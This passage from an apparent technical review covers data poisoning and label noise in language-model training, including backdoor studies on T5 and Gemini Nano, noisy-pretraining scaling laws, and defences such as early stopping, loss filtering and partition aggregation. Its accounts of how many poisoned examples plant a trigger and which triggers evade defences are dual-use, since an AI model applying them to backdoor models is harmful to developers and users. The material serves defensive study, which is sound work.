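Plant, Giuffrida and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Vulnerability to Poisoning Attacks in Low-Resource Settings*, measured this kind of loss when attackers can alter examples in the fine-tuning data. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, lost more than 30% of its performance on average across all their tasks when more than half of the data was poisoned. A fall of that size would take a classifier from 90% accuracy to roughly 60%.

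Such a severe loss is expected when this much of the data is corrupted. If the corruption consists of flipped labels in a two-way task, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones. Tasks with more possible answers tolerate more random error. With ten categories, the correct label remains the most common until about 90% of the labels are wrong, because the errors are split among the other nine. The average over tasks shows that heavy corruption ruins fine-tuning, but not how fast accuracy falls between, say, 1% and 20% corruption, which is the range that matters for careless annotation or a small attack. It also doesn't show whether smaller datasets lose accuracy sooner.

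Shares above 50% are also unrealistic for an attack, because anyone who read a few of the examples would very probably find the poison. But such shares can occur by accident in small subsets of a dataset. If ten of the shop's 1,000 reviews are in a regional dialect and six of those have the wrong label, the share is 0.6% overall but 60% among dialect reviews.

Plant and colleagues also ran the first evaluation of this kind in Basque, and found that low-resource models are vulnerable to the same form of attack. Developers who work with Basque often have little data. For example, Luu, Soroa and colleagues (2026) generated artificial translation pairs from Basque-only text to train an English-to-Basque system in *Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages through Monolingual Data and LLM*. Plant and colleagues' result shows that having little data does not protect a model, but not that it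 makes the model more vulnerable. To test that, researchers would have to cut an English fine-tuning set to the size of the Basque one, then poison the same share of the full and reduced sets. Comparing Basque directly with English can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning set size, because the two languages also differ in how much text was available for pretraining.

### Scrambled documents in a pretraining corpus

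Subramanyam and colleagues did vary size and share separately, in pretraining. They trained small eight-layer models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of English web text. In 0% to 50% of the documents, they replaced half of the tokens with random ones. Seven noise levels and three repeats at each corpus size made 63 runs. They then fitted the models' loss on held-out text (the logarithm of perplexity) with the formula

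$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is now the number of tokens, $Q$ is the share of documents left intact, and the other letters are constants. Noise appears only in the middle term, which shrinks as the corpus grows. The fitted constants imply the following rises in perplexity compared with a clean corpus of the same size. These are calculations from the formula, not direct measurements.

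| Scrambled documents | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 37% | 13% | 5% |

At each noise level, the model trained on the smallest corpus loses six to seven times as much accuracy as the one trained on the largest. This is the best direct evidence that the same share of untargeted corruption does more harm when the corpus is small. More data still helps at 50% noise, unlike in the vote between two labels. Random tokens are spread over the whole vocabulary, so the correct next token remains more common than any particular wrong one.

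In the formula, the damage always approaches zero as the corpus grows, but three corpus sizes are too few to test whether this is true. A model trained on data with a constant share of noise might always assign some probability to random tokens, which would leave some small damage at any corpus size.

A corpus with half its documents scrambled trained a model about as well as a clean corpus of half the size. The model learned almost nothing from the scrambled documents, but they did little further harm. In the fitted formula, the effective amount of data is $D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ were both about 0.40, so the exponent is about 1. Theory gives an exponent of 1 for simple additive noise and about 2 for flipped labels. The team concluded that models tolerate moderate corruption better than theory predicts, because $\gamma$ was only 0.40. But the theoretical exponents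 describe how noise reduces the effective amount of data, so they should be compared with $\gamma/\beta$ instead of $\gamma$.

Translation models tolerated corruption better. The team trained them on 500,000 to 2 million pairs of English and German sentences, and blanked out half the tokens in the corrupted pairs. The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ was 0.69, so a set with half its pairs corrupted was about as useful as a clean set 62% of its size. The team suggests that a sentence with gaps still gives useful context, whereas random replacement words can mislead the model.

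### Matched clean and poisoned runs

Halder and colleagues concentrated on the share. They trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text, with budgets from 8.7 billion tokens for the smallest model to 39.9 billion for the largest. For every poisoned run there was a clean run with the same architecture, token budget and training schedule. The team tested both on the same clean text every 500 steps and calculated the relative rise in perplexity,

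$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1.$$

Comparing models at the same training step matters because perplexity falls steeply during training, and a difference in training progress could otherwise be mistaken for damage from poison.

The poisoned examples were short chats in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger and the reply was either gibberish or French. The team used the format of a backdoor attack to study side effects on ordinary text, with larger shares of poison than backdoor studies use. Because only the poisoned examples contain the trigger, they do not directly contradict the clean examples on the same inputs. Training on them still changes the same weights and takes up part of the token budget that could have gone to clean text. The same amount of corruption without a trigger might well do more damage.

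For both kinds of poison, the rise in perplexity approximately followed $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poison share. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $a$ and a height set by $C$. At the end of the planned training, both $a$ and $C$ increased with model size. In a larger model, therefore, perplexity rises more when the poison share is high, but the same proportional cut in that share removes a larger fraction of the rise. Both values also drifted during training, so values from one checkpoint do not describe the model in general.

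The exponent $a$ determines how much removing poison reduces the damage. Removing nine-tenths of the poison cuts the damage by a factor of 100 when $a = 2$, 10 when $a = 1$, and only about 3 when $a = 0.5$.

### Why a smooth model predicts an exponent of 2

The averaging argument for dilution implies $a = 2$ because the clean model is at a minimum of the error. The poison moves the model a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the error increases with the square of that distance.

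A more elaborate smooth model of the valley doesn't change this, because the terms it adds, in $\varepsilon^3$, $\varepsilon^4$ and so on, are even smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small. Halder and colleagues prove that no smooth model of this kind can have a fractional power such as $\varepsilon^{1.3}$ as its leading term.

Developers usually stop pretraining before the model reaches a minimum of the loss. The gradient there is not zero, so the damage can include a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. The poisoned run has also seen fewer clean tokens than the clean run, which adds damage roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Both effects move the exponent towards 1. Over a limited range of poisoned shares, a mixture of the two powers could look like a single fractional exponent, so a line that looks straight on a plot does not prove that the damage follows a single power law. But Halder and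 colleagues argue that stopping early cannot by itself explain the exponents they measured in the larger models.

### Rare examples that carry much of the information

They attribute this to examples that are rare but very informative. In their simple model, each example has a size, and the large examples contain much of what there is to learn. The chance that an example's size exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so with $q = 2$, one example in 100 is larger than 10 and one in 10,000 is larger than 100.

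A learner can protect itself by capping the influence of any single example at some level $\tau$, but the cap has a price.

1. A low cap throws away information from the large clean examples. The resulting error in the estimate is of order $\tau^{-(q-1)}$.
2. A high cap lets each poisoned example pull harder. The resulting error is of order $\varepsilon\tau$.
3. The best cap makes the two errors about equal, which happens at $\tau = \varepsilon^{-1/q}$.
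4. Each error is then of order $\varepsilon^{1-1/q}$. The damage is the square of that, so $a = 2 - 2/q$.

For $q = 2$ and a poison share of 1%, the best cap is 10 and both errors are about 0.1. At a share of 0.01%, the best cap is 100 and both errors are about 0.01. Without rare, informative examples, the learner could use one fixed cap, and the damage would fall with the square of the share. Here the learner has to raise the cap as the poison becomes rarer, which lets each remaining poisoned example do more harm. Cutting the share a hundredfold therefore reduces the damage only a hundredfold, instead of ten-thousandfold. As $q$ grows and large examples become very rare, the exponent on the share returns to 2.

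Nobody sets such a cap when pretraining a language model, but Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time has a similar effect. Training quickly learns the directions in which the error curves steeply and is slow to learn the nearly flat ones. With more time, the model recovers more of the clean signal in the flat directions, but the poison also pushes the weights further along them because little pushes back. If the unlearned clean signal shrinks as $T^{-b}$ with training time $T$, and the influence of the poison grows as $T^{c}$, the two balance when

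$$a = \frac{2b}{b+c}.$$

This would also explain why the exponent drifts during training. According to the theory, it starts near 1 in small models and falls because the clean training optimum matches the test text poorly. In larger models, where the match is better, the exponent rises from near 1 towards a fractional value above 1.

There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the fitted law. Halder and colleagues measured the curvature of one model with about 168 million parameters and found the required surplus of nearly flat directions. Their estimate of how common these directions are, combined with neutral guesses for the theory's other quantities, would give an exponent of about 1.14. The argument also assumes that the training runs happened to end near the point where the two effects balance. The team describes the link to language models as an open question.

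### Few examples for each thing to learn

The calculation with the cap assumes plenty of data about everything the model has to learn. Halder and colleagues also solved the case where data are scarce. Their learner estimates $P$ separate quantities from $D$ examples, and each example provides information about only one quantity. The result depends on the number of examples per quantity, $D/P$.

When the poison share $\varepsilon$ is 1% and each quantity has 1,000 examples, each estimate rests on about 990 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poison shifts every estimate by an amount of order $\varepsilon\tau$, so the squared error is of order $\varepsilon^2\tau^2$. With only five examples per quantity, about 95% of the quantities receive no poison. The other 5% usually receive one poisoned example alongside four clean ones, which shifts the estimate by an amount of order $\tau$. Averaged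 over all quantities, the squared error is then of order $\varepsilon\tau^2$. The same share of poison does far less harm when it shifts every estimate slightly than when it shifts a few estimates a lot, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

With scarce data, the best choice of cap gives an exponent of $q/(q+2)$ instead of $2 - 2/q$.

| $q$ | Exponent with ample data | Exponent with scarce data | Reduction in damage from a hundredfold cut in share: ample data | The same cut: scarce data |
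|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.6 | 464 times | 16 times |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1,000 times | 22 times |

In simulations with $q$ between 1.5 and 4, the exponents matched these formulas. For $q = 2$, the measured exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 as the amount of data per quantity decreased. The ranking reverses when $q$ is below about 1.24, where the very largest examples dominate.

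Which exponent applies depends on the order in which one takes two limits. The ample-data exponent applies if the data per quantity grow without bound before the poison share shrinks to zero, and the scarce-data exponent applies if the share shrinks to zero while the data per quantity stay fixed. Every real corpus is finite, so the scarce-data exponent applies once there is less than about one poisoned example per quantity, that is, when $\varepsilon$ falls below $P/D$. Halder and colleagues accordingly expect their pretraining law to hold only above a threshold of this kind. A developer who measured the damage at a share of several percent and extended the line down to a thousandth of a percent could greatly underestimate it.

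The theory suggests that removing most of the bad examples helps less in a small fine-tuning set than in a large one, because each remaining bad example may account for much of what the model learns about some kind of input. However, the exact results are for a form of linear regression, and the pretraining runs did not vary the amount of data separately from model size.

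## Overfitting and memorisation in small training sets

Clean labels outweigh random errors only if the model averages over similar examples. A large model can also memorise individual examples, including their wrong labels, and a small training set makes this easier.

### Memorisation, overfitting and backdoors

Suppose one of the shop's annotators marked a complaint about a dead charger as positive. If the classifier returns "positive" for that exact text but still marks similar complaints negative, it has memorised the example. If it also begins to mark new complaints about chargers positive, it has overfitted. Memorisation can happen without overfitting. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on four-digit additions, some of them with wrong answers. The models memorised the wrong answers, but this did little harm to their arithmetic. Even when they returned a memorised error, they computed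 the intermediate results of the addition.

A backdoor, by contrast, is a rule that works on new inputs. The shop's classifier applies its "blue heron" rule to reviews that weren't in its training data, so in a sense it has generalised well from the poisoned examples.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Google's T5 language model on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, five for judging sentiment and five for detecting toxic comments. Training made ten passes over the data. They put 20 to 400 poisoned examples into five of the datasets, which taught the model to treat texts that mention James Bond as positive. With enough poisoned examples, models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all negative texts that mentioned him, across thirteen datasets not used in training. Their accuracy on ordinary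 inputs did not change.

Some backdoors are close to pure memorisation. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini Nano (1.8 billion parameters) on 1,000 programming examples, a fifth of which they had replaced with copies of one request and an answer containing a random cryptographic key. Given that request, the best models reproduced keys of up to 100 characters in full. They produced no part of the key for other requests, and a close paraphrase of that request did not activate the backdoor.

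### Passes and capacity per example

Models memorise small training sets more readily, partly because training repeats each example more often. For example, training for 10,000 steps on batches of ten shows the model 100,000 examples, counting repeats, whatever the size of the set.

| | Set of 1,000 examples | Set of 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 100 | 1 |
| Updates that include a given poisoned example | 100 | 1 |
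| Presentations of poison if 20 examples are poisoned | 2,000 | 20 |
| Presentations of poison if 2% of examples are poisoned | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Total exposure to poison depends on the poisoned share of the data when models train for the same number of steps, but on the number of poisoned examples when they make the same number of passes, because a larger set then means longer training. The 72 pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues were closer to the second case, since models with larger corpora trained for longer. Results from such runs may understate the risk to a small set that a developer repeats many times. However, twenty poisoned examples seen a hundred times each are probably less effective than 2,000 different ones, because repetition teaches the model their exact wording as well as the trigger.

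Developers tend to repeat small training sets. One pass over 1,000 examples in batches of ten gives 100 updates, which may be too few to learn the task. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 made two passes over more than 2 million fine-tuning examples, while LIMO's developers made 15 passes over a curated set of reasoning examples.

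Their own experiments separate the effect of repetition from that of training set size. They fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on between 200 and 51,200 worked solutions and measured the share of tokens in its training examples that the model predicted correctly. This was 76% after one pass, 92% after eight and 98% after 16. After 16 passes, accuracy was nearly perfect whether the set held 200 examples or 3,200. Over this range, then, small sets lead to memorisation because developers repeat them, rather than because of their size.

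Mixing in other text doesn't prevent memorisation either. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on invented documents together with ordinary web text, and the models still quickly memorised the invented ones word for word.

A small set also leaves more spare capacity per example. A LoRA setup with 200 pairs of thin matrices, each pair holding 65,536 numbers, trains about 13 million weights. That is 13,000 weights per example for a set of 1,000, but only 131 for a set of 100,000. Lin and colleagues varied the LoRA rank, which is the width of the thin matrices, and counted how many characters of a 100-character key the model reproduced. It reproduced none at rank 4, 32 at rank 8, 47 at rank 16 and all 100 at ranks 32 and 64. With a 1,000-character key, it reproduced only 59 characters even at rank 64. The conditions were extreme, with 200 identical copies of the poisoned example in a set of 1,000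 and up to 100 passes of training. The set size stayed fixed, so the experiment measures only the effect of capacity.

### How BERT fits wrong labels

Early studies of label noise in pretrained models mostly used BERT. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained BERT to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text, after randomly scrambling up to half of the labels. They saw three phases in training.

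1. In the fitting phase, performance rose quickly on both the training data and new text as BERT learned simple patterns that explained most of the labels.
2. In the settling phase, performance levelled off for several passes. BERT ignored the wrong labels and kept predicting the right ones.
3. In the memorisation phase, it learned the wrong labels one by one, and performance on new text fell.

During the settling phase, 30% noise lowered performance by only 0.9%. More noise shortened this phase. Two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, went through the same phases, but a BERT model without pretraining had no settling phase. With clean labels, BERT did not overfit, however long it was trained.

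BERT tolerated noise but generalised poorly from few examples. Tänzer and colleagues removed all but 5 to 95 of the sentences that contained place names. BERT still labelled the place names in the remaining training sentences about as well as before, but did much worse on those in new sentences, so it had memorised the training examples. It needed about 25 examples of a category before it recognised any new case, and performance levelled off at around 100. In a biomedical dataset, it needed almost 50 before it recognised any. Performance depended on the number of examples of that category, even though the training set as a whole was still large.

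Models also tolerate random label errors relatively well. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) compared them with errors from automatic labelling rules, such as one that assigns the topic "Africa" to any headline that names an African country. When they gave random wrong labels to 70% of a set of 108,000 English news items, accuracy dropped by only about 10%. Accuracy dropped by up to 35% on a set of Hausa news headlines in which the rules had mislabelled 50% of the items.

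The news items fall into four categories, so the correct label is still the most common one even with 70% random noise. But labelling rules mislabel similar texts in the same way, so the wrong label can be the most common one for a whole group of inputs, and more data labelled by the same rule would not help.

The realistic noise occurred only in the small sets. The Hausa and Yorùbá sets had 2,045 and 1,340 training examples, while the English sets had 21,246 and 108,000. The language and the version of BERT also differed. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the extra damage came from the kind of error and how much from the small number of examples.

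### Wrong labels and repetition in larger models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) repeats the random-flip test on three later models, though none is recent. It reports their accuracy on positive and negative Yelp reviews.

| Flipped labels | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | Llama-2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
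| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

All three models stay fairly accurate with 20% of labels flipped, but their accuracy falls sharply at 40%. A classifier that averaged over many similar reviews would lose little even at 40%. Qwen2's 57.7% is close to what it would score by copying the label of the single most similar training review, which is wrong 40% of the time. Copying labels this way would be memorisation, although one training run can't confirm that Qwen2 does it. Some results are erratic. Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none, and on a question-answering task its score went from 79 to 52 to 74 as noise rose from 20% to 40%. Typing errors in the reviews, with the labels left correct, lowered scores by less than half a point at every level.

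Other recent work suggests that repetition can help. Kopiczko and colleagues found that, with the same number of updates, 128 passes over 400 worked solutions beat one pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points on difficult mathematics and science questions. The model's loss on held-out solutions rose steadily, which is the usual sign of overfitting, but its answers improved until it had memorised the training set, and then levelled off. Some of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers, which it did in only 24% of attempts after one pass, against 89% after 32 passes.

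Solutions with wrong final answers did no harm in these experiments. After 16 passes, a model trained only on such solutions scored 29.3% on the science questions, against 23.4% for one trained only on correct solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems and still taught useful reasoning. An attacker's examples would differ from these because they would all teach the same bad behaviour.

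Repeating even clean data helps only up to a point. The average score of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% after 128. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that the developers of SmolLM2 saw the gains from repeating mathematics data in pretraining level off after about ten passes.

These experiments did not include a backdoor, but a developer who chooses 128 passes over 400 examples instead of one pass over 51,200 trains the model on each poisoned example 128 times instead of once. Wan and colleagues found that their backdoor's success rose most between the third and sixth pass, which this developer would reach very early in training.

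### Training less

Model developers can limit how closely a model fits its training data by making fewer passes over the data, lowering the learning rate or reducing the model's capacity to change. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) tested all three on RoBERTa in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. They found that the model learned its main task first and the backdoor later, much as BERT had learned general patterns before it learned scrambled labels. Stopping training between these stages should let the model learn most of the task and little of the backdoor.

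| Study and trigger | Change in training | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Qin and colleagues, inserted word | Bottleneck from 32 to 4 | 97.2% to 8.1% | 94.5% to 93.7% |
| Same study, inserted sentence | 10 passes to 1 | 99.9% to 35.2% | 94.9% to 90.8% |
| Same study, biblical style | 10 passes to 1 | 86.2% to 61.8% | 94.2% to 93.8% |
| Same study, biblical style | Learning rate cut by a factor of 40 | 86.2% to 42.2% | 94.2% to 91.8% |
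| Wan and colleagues, a name | 10 passes to 2 | 92.8% to 21.4% | 4.5% lower |
| Same study, a name | Learning rate cut by a factor of 10 | 92.8% to 29.9% | 8.0% lower |

All of the changes weaken the backdoor, but they help less when the trigger is a style or sentence structure than when it is an inserted word. The model learns an inserted word late because it is a small detail, but it learns a style or structure sooner because that affects the whole text. Even with the tightest bottleneck, attacks that used sentence structure as the trigger still succeeded 42% of the time at a 10% poison share and 66% at 20%.

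A lower learning rate delays overfitting more than it prevents it. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a low rate kept perplexity on test answers fairly low for ten passes, but that perplexity had risen to 16 after 20 passes, about the same as with a rate ten times higher.

Ordinary LoRA did not stop the attacks, so Zhu, Qin and colleagues added a small network that produces all the trained weights from one vector. The vector first passes through the bottleneck in the table, a layer of 1 to 256 numbers. The researchers describe this as a cut in capacity, but even a bottleneck of one number allows any combination of weights, because the small network's last layer is also trained and has a separate output for every weight. The bottleneck probably works by slowing training down, as a lower learning rate does.

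Evidence on other ways of training fewer weights is mixed, so a developer can't assume that they reduce memorisation. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that with 40% of labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. It also cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues that found LoRA and similar methods more robust to label noise. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that training only the last layers of Llama 3 delayed overfitting but ultimately made it worse. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a comparison in which training only the output layer carried the highest risk of memorisation.

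Early stopping also requires a way to decide when to stop. For random label noise, developers can stop when accuracy on a held-out set peaks, and Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues found that this often works even when the held-out labels are noisy too. But small datasets leave few examples to hold out. The Yorùbá set had 189 validation examples, which gives a standard error of over three percentage points at an accuracy of around 70%. A held-out set of any size can't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger, so the developer has to give up some accuracy without knowing whether the training data is poisoned.

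### Removing examples with high loss

A developer can use the delay before the model learns the bad examples to find them, instead of stopping training early. After a short period of training, the model still assigns a low probability to labels that contradict the general pattern, so examples with these labels have a high loss (the negative logarithm of that probability).

Separating training examples by their loss works very well for finding random errors. Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for four passes and split the examples into a high-loss and a low-loss group. When 10% of the labels were scrambled, the high-loss group contained 96% of the wrong labels, and 92% of the examples in that group were mislabelled. At those rates, a shop with 100 random errors among 1,000 reviews would catch 96 of them and lose about eight correctly labelled reviews.

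Loss is less useful for finding systematic label errors than random ones, which do less damage. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues found that loss separated right from wrong labels well under random noise, but much less well in the Hausa and Yorùbá datasets, because BERT learned the errors made by labelling rules about as fast as the correct labels.

Loss only partly separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model for two passes on data with 100 poisoned examples, then ranked the training set by loss. Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss eliminated half of the poisoned ones. In a set of roughly 5,000, that means discarding about 265 clean examples to remove 50 poisoned ones. After retraining on the rest, the model misclassified 35.2% of negative texts containing the trigger, down from 92.8%, and lost 3.0% of its ordinary accuracy.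 Some of the remaining errors would be ordinary mistakes. The filter may also have worked better than it otherwise would, because the team had chosen poisoned examples that were hard for a similar model.

The timing of the ranking matters a great deal. When Wan and colleagues ranked the examples before any fine-tuning, they had to discard 22.4% of the data to remove half of the poison. After six passes they had to discard 53.2%, which is slightly worse than discarding half of the data at random, because the model had learned the poisoned examples and their loss was low. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned has no direct way to find the right moment to rank them.

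### The cost to rare and difficult examples

All of these remedies depend on the model learning poison later than clean data, but it also learns rare and difficult clean examples late. Zhu, Qin and colleagues tested this without any poison. They mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news items, and the model had to sort the reviews by sentiment and the news items by topic. They restricted training in the same ways as before.

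| Training | Accuracy on reviews (6,920 examples) | Accuracy on news (464 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 32 | 94.56% | 95.42% |
| Bottleneck of 1 | 92.20% | 71.21% |
| 10 passes | 94.95% | 92.79% |
| 1 pass | 93.68% | 83.92% |
| Learning rate 0.000005 | 94.23% | 93.05% |
| Learning rate 0.0000005 | 91.93% | 69.13% |

Accuracy falls by 1 to 3 points on the reviews and by 9 to 24 points on the news items. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice the drop on news items, since they make up 6% of the data. The team presents the result as further evidence that models learn in two stages, and it also measures the defence's side effects.

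Simple backdoors in fine-tuning often need around 50 poisoned examples, which falls within the range of 25 to 100 clean examples that BERT needed to learn a category of names. These figures come from different models and tasks, so the overlap may be partly coincidence. Still, if training stops too early for a model to learn from 50 poisoned examples, it will probably also stop too early for the model to learn a legitimate category with 50 examples.

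Loss filters have the same problem. Tänzer and colleagues listed the training sentences that BERT most often learned and then forgot. The top sentence contained an incorrect label, but the next four were ordinary headlines in an unusual format, such as golf scores and cricket fixtures. A loss filter cannot distinguish the two kinds because it measures only how difficult each sentence is for the model.

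A large dataset that loses 6% of its examples may still have hundreds of every kind. The shop would lose 63 of its 1,000 reviews, and these could include most of the reviews of an unusual product or in a regional dialect. A category with 30 reviews could easily fall below the 25 or so that BERT needed to recognise a category at all. The remedies are therefore likely to do more harm in a small training set, where repetition also makes them most necessary.

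Some newer methods use other signs of poison. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2025) describes a method that finds recurring elements in the training data, which a model can memorise, and tests whether each one changes the model's output as a trigger would. This test would not flag an unusual but honest review. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a few dozen examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. A detector trained on so few examples would overfit, so the method compares every other example with them using features learned from a separate dataset. Against attacks without a trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the data. The team tested it only on images.

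## Reliance on pretrained representations

A model that starts from good features needs few examples to learn something new. This helps it learn a developer's task from a small clean dataset, but it may also help it learn a backdoor from a handful of poisoned examples.

### Protection and exposure

The argument that pretraining protects a model runs as follows.

1. Pretraining gives the model features that place similar texts close together. Complaints about chargers end up near other complaints and far from praise.
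2. With such features, a few clean labels are enough to show the model which texts are negative.
3. A larger dataset therefore contains many separate subsets, each sufficient to teach the task.
4. To change what the data as a whole supports, an attacker has to corrupt a large part of these subsets.

The argument that pretraining exposes a model starts from the same features.

1. Pretrained features also represent the things an attacker might use as a trigger, such as a phrase, a writing style or a kind of task.
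2. A model needs few examples to attach a new behaviour to a feature it already has.
3. Training adjusts the weights in the same way for honest and poisoned examples.
4. An attacker therefore needs only a few poisoned examples.

Pretraining could make the same model more robust to random label errors and easier to backdoor, because the two effects apply to different inputs. On ordinary complaints, correct labels counteract flipped ones, and good features help the model recognise which complaints are similar. Clean examples don't directly counteract a backdoor, so fast learning helps the attacker in that case.

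Some evidence that pretraining protects models comes from BERT, which went through a phase of ignoring wrong labels only if it was pretrained. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied untargeted attacks on linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. With 3% poison, the best known attacks raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of handwritten digits, but by more than 30 on a set of Enron emails. The attacks did less damage when the classes were far apart relative to their spread and the attacker could not add very extreme examples. Pretrained features that separate the classes well should therefore help, although this experiment did not compare features with and without pretraining.

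In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks, plus ten poisoned examples of another task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned poems mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a year or a country. There was no trigger phrase, so the models had to recognise the task itself. Eleven of the models, each in its most vulnerable configuration, included the chosen content in more than 70% of new poems. On unrelated tasks, the content appeared in under 0.5% of outputs on average.

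In some runs, the poisoned poems mentioned different members of a category instead of one fixed item. This worked better than a fixed item when the category was years, but much worse when it was people's names. One explanation is that the models already had a clear representation of years as a group. However, category attacks were more likely to succeed by chance, because any member of the category counted as a success. The clean data also contained no examples of the poisoned task, so nothing in it competed directly with the ten poisoned examples.

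### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) formalise the protection argument in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. For a given input, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible learner can reliably predict the correct label. They conjecture that, for a possibly poisoned training set of $N$ examples, no defence can tolerate more than $\Theta(N/n)$ poisoned examples, meaning about $N/n$ up to a constant factor. The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of clean data and can insert and remove examples.

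The table shows what this means for the shop if the constant factor is 1.

| Clean examples needed ($n$) | Tolerable poison in 10,000 reviews | Tolerable poison in 1,000 reviews | Tolerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| 20 | 500 | 50 | 5% |

If better features cut the number of clean examples needed, $n$, from 100 to 20, the shop could in principle tolerate five times as much poison. The share of poisoned data it can tolerate depends only on $n$, so the number of poisoned examples it can tolerate grows with the dataset.

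Intuitively, a learner needs a clean sample of $n$ examples to learn the task. If one example in $n$ is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ contains one poisoned example on average. With $n = 100$, about 37% of samples are clean when 1% of the data is poisoned, but only 0.6% are clean when 5% is poisoned.

Wang and colleagues also give a more general argument. Suppose two possible distributions of clean data differ in only 1% of examples but require different answers to some input. A learner needs on the order of 100 examples, or more, to distinguish them. But an attacker who alters 1% of the training set can make one distribution look exactly like the other. The smaller the difference between the distributions, the more data the learner needs and the less the attacker has to change.

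The conjecture applies to each input separately. A plain complaint might need 20 clean examples, while a sarcastic one in a regional dialect might need 1,000. In a set of 10,000 reviews, the limit would then be 500 poisoned examples for the plain complaint but only 10 for the sarcastic one.

Wang and colleagues prove this scaling for several idealised tasks, two of which show the effect of good features. In one, a "pre-trained, perfect feature extractor" has already sorted the inputs into $k$ groups, so the learner only has to learn each group's label, and the tolerable share of poison is proportional to $1/k$. In the other, $m$ different inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each label, and the tolerable share is proportional to $1/m$. Suppose the shop sorts 500 products into ten departments. The tolerable share is on the order of 1/10 with perfect features and 1/500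 with no useful features.

Real features fall somewhere in between. Suya and colleagues point out that $n$ is usually unknown and hard to determine, and that the conjecture can be too pessimistic about untargeted attacks that only insert examples.

The $N/n$ rule also seems too pessimistic when clean labels are very noisy. Suppose customers label a certain kind of review positive 51% of the time. A majority vote needs about 6,800 of these labels to pick "positive" with 95% reliability, so the rule allows only one or two poisoned labels in 10,000. Yet an attacker would have to flip about 100 of the 10,000 to produce a tie. This gap grows as the labels get closer to an even split, so a constant factor can't explain it. The rule is most useful for tasks on which clean labels mostly agree.

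### Certified defences that partition the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a defence that can guarantee some of its answers against poisoning.

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups according to its content.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. The models vote on every new input, and the most common answer wins.

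Inserting or removing one example changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote. One changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two. If the winner leads by $g$ votes, an attacker who makes fewer than $g/2$ insertions or removals can't change the answer. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds whichever examples the attacker chooses.

Suppose the shop divides 10,000 reviews into 100 groups of 100, and 80 of the 100 models call a certain review negative. That answer leads by 60 votes, so it is safe against 29 changes. If 20 reviews are enough to train a model equally well, the shop can use 500 groups. The same 80% majority then leads by 300 votes and is safe against 149 changes. The guarantee grows in proportion to $N/n$, as the conjecture's limit does. Wang and colleagues conclude that, if the conjecture is true, this defence with the most data-efficient learner is within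 a constant factor of the best possible defence.

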